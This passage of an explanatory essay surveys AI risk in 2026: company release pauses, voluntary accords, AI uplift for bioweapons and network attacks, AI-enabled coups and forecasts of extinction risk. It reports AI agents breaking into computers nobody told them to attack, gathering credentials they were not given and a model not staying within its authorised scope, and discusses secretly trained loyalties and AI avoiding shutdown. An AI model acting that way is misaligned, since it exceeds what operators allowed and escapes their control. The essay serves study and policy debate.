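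OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is probably the best evidence that a company will act on a warning before anyone outside it gets hurt, because delaying a release gives competitors a chance to gain ground. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after that report, so the decision meant giving up one version and accepting a short delay.

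Companies can evidently stop despite competition. But the pauses were short, and the company that wanted to resume also decided when it was safe. We can learn little from these pauses about whether a company would stop for a year if it couldn't find a fix, or whether its rivals would wait.

### Calls to slow down

Dario Amodei took up that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and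 security concerns.

Allowing evaluators inside is the easiest of the three steps because a company can do it alone. The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring found flaws within three weeks. A weakness of the arrangement was that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently say what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The reviewers said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

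The American government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it, and it does not commit the companies to slow down.

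An accord of this kind depends on publicity, because customers and voters can't punish failures they never hear about. Manifold Security, which sells protection against such failures, counted 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators didn't intend. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose these incidents and fully explained the cause in only 24 percent of cases, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

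## Catastrophe through human use of AI

In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. A system that does exactly what its operator asks can do as much harm if the operator wants to hurt people. Such an operator could use AI to help make a biological weapon, attack the computers that run essential services, or seize or keep control of a state.

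### Why attackers don't have to wait

A hospital that adopts AI has to change how its staff work, satisfy regulators and make sure the system rarely fails, but an attacker can skip all of this. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse.

Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools. Suppose an AI system gets into a computer network in only 10 percent of attempts. No bank would buy a product that failed so often, but an attacker who tried 30 networks would have about a 96 percent chance of getting into at least one. This advantage is much smaller in biology, where a failed attempt can waste weeks of work and may alert the police.

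### Biological weapons

AI can explain published science and suggest why an experiment failed, but it can't supply materials or equipment. It may also be a poor way to learn the hands-on skills that biologists pick up by working beside someone experienced. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI can make up for a lack of training.

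In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

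So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. From the pooled results of all five tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also started more of the tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so AI may keep some beginners from giving up early. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

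These results are reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but newer models are much more capable, and trained scientists are better at spotting an AI system's wrong suggestions. On the other hand, the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, and make all the steps work together.

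AI companies decide in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold but could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. The companies apply these thresholds to their own products, and a rating doesn't measure how many more attacks would succeed.

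Anthropic's judgement and the trial are compatible, because AI could help a capable group a great deal while doing little for an isolated beginner. Few capable groups would want to release a disease that could spread to their own side, but one such release would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Cyberattacks on essential services

The evidence on hacking is newer and more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and measures whether AI models can take them over. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that the model took over the whole network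 in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending or monitoring the network. A later version of Mythos also solved a simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. If the runs were independent, the model's true success rate under these conditions is very probably above 78 percent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol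 failed every time.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and there were no security staff to respond. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach protected parts of the network more easily than AISI intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated Hard and none rated Elite.

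Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations resist cyberattacks, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

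Getting into a network is also only part of an attack on an essential service. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would have to shut the service down in many places at once and keep crews from restoring it. AISI's tests provide little evidence about whether attackers could do this.

A recent attack on the British government did much less damage. On 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions took its online services for benefits and pensions offline after detecting intruders. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that regular payments continued and that the department brought in 600 extra staff to answer phones. One major benefits website was working again after six days, but others were still down. The department had kept other ways of serving people, so losing its websites didn't leave claimants and pensioners without money.

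UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers who hacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had used AI tools, judging partly by the speed of the attack. But ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) points out that the government hasn't said how they got in or whether AI agents ran the attack themselves. The hack is therefore weak evidence of what AI can add to a cyberattack.

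The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This raises the risk for organisations that had been safe mainly because nobody had bothered to attack them.

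### A small group seizing the state

The third danger is that AI that can replace soldiers and officials would let people seize power with far fewer helpers, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. A head of government could make such systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into models that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

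A plot is much easier to hide when it needs fewer people. Suppose a coup requires 200 officers and officials, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is under 2 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 10, that chance rises to about 82 percent.

The plotters would still need a way to use force and to make people obey afterwards. In 2026 armies and ministries still consisted mostly of people who could refuse, and several competing companies had models of similar ability. Slow adoption therefore gives some protection here, though not against hacking. It would give less if one group's systems were so far ahead that they could break into everyone else's. A leader already in office could also move gradually, automating the police first and the army later, without doing anything that looked like a coup.

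This argument depends mainly on reasoning about future systems, so it has less direct evidence than the warnings about hacking. But the result could be very hard to undo. Even the ruler might not stay in control, because plotters who used AI to avoid relying on people would have few people left to check whether the AI was loyal to them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check models for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and avoid giving a few people exclusive access to the most capable models. Publishing a powerful model is one way to spread access, but it would also give that model to hackers.

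### How one tool can help both sides at different speeds

The offence-defence balance is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a technology. In computer security, both sides want to find flaws in software, so the same tool helps both. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of flaws, and that anyone could download them. Defenders used them well, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Defences were weaker on the early internet, where malicious programs spread by themselves from computer to computer and 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites.

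Even when a tool finds the same software flaw for an attacker and a defender on the same day, the attacker can act sooner. An attacker can try to exploit it within hours. The defender has to repair the software, check that the repair breaks nothing else, and get every customer to install it. A hospital may have to wait until it can safely turn a machine off, and a power company may own equipment that nobody can update at all.

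Slow adaptation may protect jobs, but it also delays defence. Attackers can use a new model immediately, while the organisations they attack have to find money, train staff and replace old systems. The NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. Many schools, hospitals and small public bodies will probably fall behind, while technology companies keep up.

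In biology, defenders are probably at a greater disadvantage. AI might design a vaccine quickly, but trials and manufacturing take time, and a contagious disease can spread while people wait.

### Thompson's argument and the reply

Thompson finds the "normal technology" view convincing about jobs and growth but not about danger. Earlier technologies also created new risks, but he notes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his worry, AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers don't foresee. They say he thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous, though he doesn't specify the rules.

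In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on non-proliferation, which means preventing harm by restricting who can obtain a dangerous capability. It has partly worked for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no similar bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known. Anyone can also download open models, which trail the best closed ones by "at most a few months, not years". To keep people from getting dangerous models, governments would have to restrict publication and perhaps research as well. A cheaper way of training models could then suddenly make those restrictions ineffective.

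Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. To counter hacking, they want to pay people who report security flaws and to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. To counter biological threats, they want better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and closer tracking of dangerous substances. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

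They admit that governments have done little of this. A president can restrict a few companies by decree, but resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the American federal government has a reputation for struggling to provide. Britain has a similar problem. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations there exposed to AI-assisted attacks.

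### What a few months' delay is worth

Restrictions can still be useful despite the short lag between closed and open models. OpenAI was already using GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra in September, but only Astra could solve Zero Energy. A few months can therefore make a large difference to what an attacker can do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

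How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose 10,000 organisations have a flaw that a new model can find, and their defenders get the model before attackers do.

| Time defenders take to fix half the remaining systems | Still exposed after a 3-month delay | Still exposed after a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,250 | About 160 |
| 6 months | About 7,070 | 5,000 |
| 2 years | About 9,170 | About 8,410 |

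If defenders fix half the remaining vulnerable systems every month, a three-month delay protects almost nine tenths of them. If fixing half takes two years, the same delay protects fewer than one in ten. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that delay and resilience are more effective together than separately, and that restricting a model without helping defenders mostly postpones the damage.

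The delay will also be short if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about open models. If the gap is the same for hacking, by early 2027 anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra and remove its safeguards. Attackers already combine free hacking tools with cheap open models, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

### Where recovery is not enough

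Resilience works best when people can recover and learn from each failure. The British benefits department could restore its websites and then review its defences. But nobody can bring back the people killed by an engineered disease, and citizens may be unable to investigate a coup after it succeeds. A society has to prevent the first such disaster or at least keep it small.

Some of what Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience is a form of non-proliferation, applied to materials instead of AI models. Screening orders for genetic material, for example, restricts who can obtain a dangerous capability. It also has a physical bottleneck, which restrictions on AI lack. The strongest version of their position is therefore to put restrictions wherever they are hardest to get around, which in biology may well be at the laboratory supplier. But screening would protect less if an attacker could make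 the material without a supplier, and if that became easy, the case for restricting the models themselves would be much stronger.

Thompson's position is most convincing for a model that could help cause a permanent catastrophe and that nobody else could match for some time. Blocking or delaying its release could then prevent the catastrophe. His argument is weaker for ordinary hacking, where restrictions would also take useful tools away from defenders.

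In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock suggest that governments can prepare without first settling this dispute, by building the ability to regulate now while putting only negligible burdens on AI companies. Their proposal includes expert staff, the power to demand information, tests before release, and protection for employees who report dangers. Protected employees could also reveal a secret loyalty in a model that outsiders might never find.

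Their plan assumes that governments will recognise a serious danger in time to act. AISI tests models before release, but it still expected Zero Energy to last longer than it did. Governments would probably need to agree in advance which test results would block a release, especially for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

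## What probability estimates are worth

A government's decision on whether to block the release of an AI model should depend partly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

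These estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experts and trained forecasters, or splitting an argument into premises and multiplying their probabilities, as Carlsmith did. All these methods rely on judgement because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate from, as insurers have for car crashes. The answers depend heavily on who gives them and on the definition of catastrophe used in the question.

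### Asking AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest results. It came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people and about 10 percent replied. The survey probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

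In the main question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, up from 5 and 16.2 percent in 2023. The doubling of the median exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more, so the median would have fallen below 10 percent if slightly more than 1 percent of all the researchers had answered below 10 percent instead.

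Researchers also disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 percent and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Worried researchers may be more likely to reply, but this probably doesn't explain the result. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that researchers who had thought little about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5 percent as everyone else. AI researchers in general may still be biased, because they may have chosen the field believing that AI will change the world.

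A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked attendees of a Harvard event a slightly altered version of the question, and their median answer was about 50 percent even before the event began. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 AI models instead. The models' answers add little independent evidence, since they presumably reflect what people have written about the risk.

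### How wording changes the answer

The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the 10 percent figure is not researchers' estimate of the chance that everyone dies. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the figure refers to extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

The format of the answer can matter too. In another study, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than answers given as percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the risk was tiny would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and that this effect has appeared only once. That is a reasonable defence of the survey, but the experiment still suggests that some people have no stable number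 in mind.

Estimates also depend heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe could be anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, sets the threshold at the deaths of 10 percent of the world's population, or more than 800 million people.

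### Experts and trained forecasters

The Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them experts and half superforecasters. They used arguments to try to persuade each other. Forecasts for 2100 couldn't be checked for decades, so the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting each other's forecasts. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. Few people changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

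The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel, which it launched with 339 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026 about two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 five times as high in the rapid future as in the slow one.

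| Who answered | What counted | Deadline | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
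| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% |

The two 10 percent figures cover different outcomes. The researchers' figure includes a takeover that leaves everyone alive, which the panel's figure excludes. An epidemic that killed a billion people would count toward the panel's figure but probably not the researchers', because humanity could recover.

The panel's results can't simply be combined into one overall risk, because that would require the probability of rapid progress. The Institute instead asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that the rapid scenario fitted best, and the average answer was 23 percent. An expert who was certain of that share would be predicting that most of the panel would reject the scenario. The Institute's report first presented the figure as the scenario's probability, and the Institute corrected it after readers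 objected, according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Arrival dates are a separate question

How soon someone expects very capable AI doesn't determine how dangerous they think it will be. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the 2023 survey, that date had moved up to 2047, but the median chance researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome had stayed at 5 percent throughout.

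By December 2024, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042, but not to be able to take over every occupation until 2098. A machine that could do every task should also be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many researchers hadn't thought the two questions through together. The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, where the dates were 2047 and 2116.

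Different definitions of AGI explain much of the disagreement about when it will arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22 percent said AGI already existed, defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a higher bar, requiring AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2050, assuming it does so before 2100. The same panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030.

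### Sceptics and worried experts

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether a long debate among 22 people could narrow their disagreement. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other.

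The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Their own forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow their gap of 20 percentage points by only about 1 point. The attack on Hugging Face is partly relevant to this question because the agents gathered credentials that nobody had given them. But it did not show that a system could survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

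The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly the world can change, and evidence from the next few years may not settle that. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can identify some reasons for the dispute but can't show how common each view is.

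### The case against using these numbers

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base decisions on estimates of existential risk from AI (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers' accidents, but no past event is similar enough to an AI takeover to provide a basis for estimating its probability. Animal extinctions, for example, are not evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence.

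A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, though it has never happened, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much rarer large ones should be. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without such a theory or similar past cases, forecasters are guessing. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times lower.

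They also argue that a forecaster's record can't reveal whether that person exaggerates very small risks. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by little even then. Under a common scoring method, the difference in their average scores is proportional to ε², where ε is the 1 percent floor. Random variation in the scores is far larger, so the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly

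1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

This result depends on mixing rare events with more common ones. Suppose both forecasters answered 1,000 separate questions about events with a true probability of 0.1 percent. The exaggerator would expect about ten of the events to happen and the other would expect one, so researchers could usually tell who was right by counting how many did. They can therefore test whether someone exaggerates the probability of rare events other than extinction. But they can't test whether the same person judges extinction equally well, so they would have to assume it.

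### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated what AI would be able to do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters also expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by only 6 to 11 percent a year. Epoch AI put the growth rate at 34 to 91 percent.

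These results weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations. They wrote that anyone who relies on these estimates should use the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts', because people trained in forecasting usually do better than specialists. Both groups were badly wrong about the Olympiad, but the superforecasters were further off.

Forecasters have often overestimated AI's effects on work, as Hinton did with radiologists and executives did with job cuts. So it would be a mistake to raise every estimate of catastrophe just because forecasters underestimated AI's abilities.

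Even an excellent record of predicting AI's abilities would leave most of the argument about extinction untested. Predicting when AI will win a maths competition takes knowledge of research trends, but predicting a takeover also requires knowing what goals training produces, whether companies would switch off a dangerous system, and whether other people could stop it. Some of these steps can be tested separately, but a forecaster who is right about one may be wrong about the others.

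### Why multiplying premises doesn't avoid the problem

Breaking an argument into steps shows where people disagree, but each step still needs a guess, and how an analyst treats uncertainty about those guesses can change the result. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts his best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent. He argues that averages mislead when the possible answers differ by several orders of magnitude, and that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

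Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 60 percent. The risk is then probably low, as Bates argues, but the average is 6.9 percent. The average is the right figure for calculating expected deaths because it includes the less likely case of a 60 percent risk. Using the most likely figure, 1 percent, would make an expensive precaution look less worthwhile than it is.

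### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

AI Impacts replies to critics that governments can't avoid guessing, because every decision to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on what will happen. If a rule's only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, it is worth its cost when

probability of catastrophe > cost of the rule / (loss from catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as a rule that removes a fifth of the risk. The rule is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5 percent. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the probability is lower. The tournament experts' estimate of 3 percent would justify the rule, but the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would not. If the rule cost a tenth as much, both estimates would justify it.

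The dispute therefore matters most for drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and many people with high estimates could support those too. For more drastic measures, the two argue that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. Neither a probability implied by a decision nor an unexplained belief that the risk is low provides that justification. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, one reader similarly asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

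Another reader pointed out that a low estimate may assume that people will act to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and governments were sure to deflect it, the chance of a collision would be close to zero, but only because of the mission, so the low chance would not be a reason to cancel it. Similarly, a forecaster might put the risk from AI at 1 percent because they expect governments to regulate it, and that estimate would not show that regulation is unnecessary.

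Asking forecasters for the probability of catastrophe with and without a particular rule would be more useful than asking for a single estimate. The 2026 panel's comparison of slow and rapid progress comes closer to this, but AI that develops slowly because research is hard could pose different risks from AI that governments hold back. If a forecaster gave 4 percent without the rule and 3 percent with it, the rule would reduce the estimated risk by 1 percentage point. A bias that added the same amount to both answers would not change this difference, but one that doubled both answers would double it.
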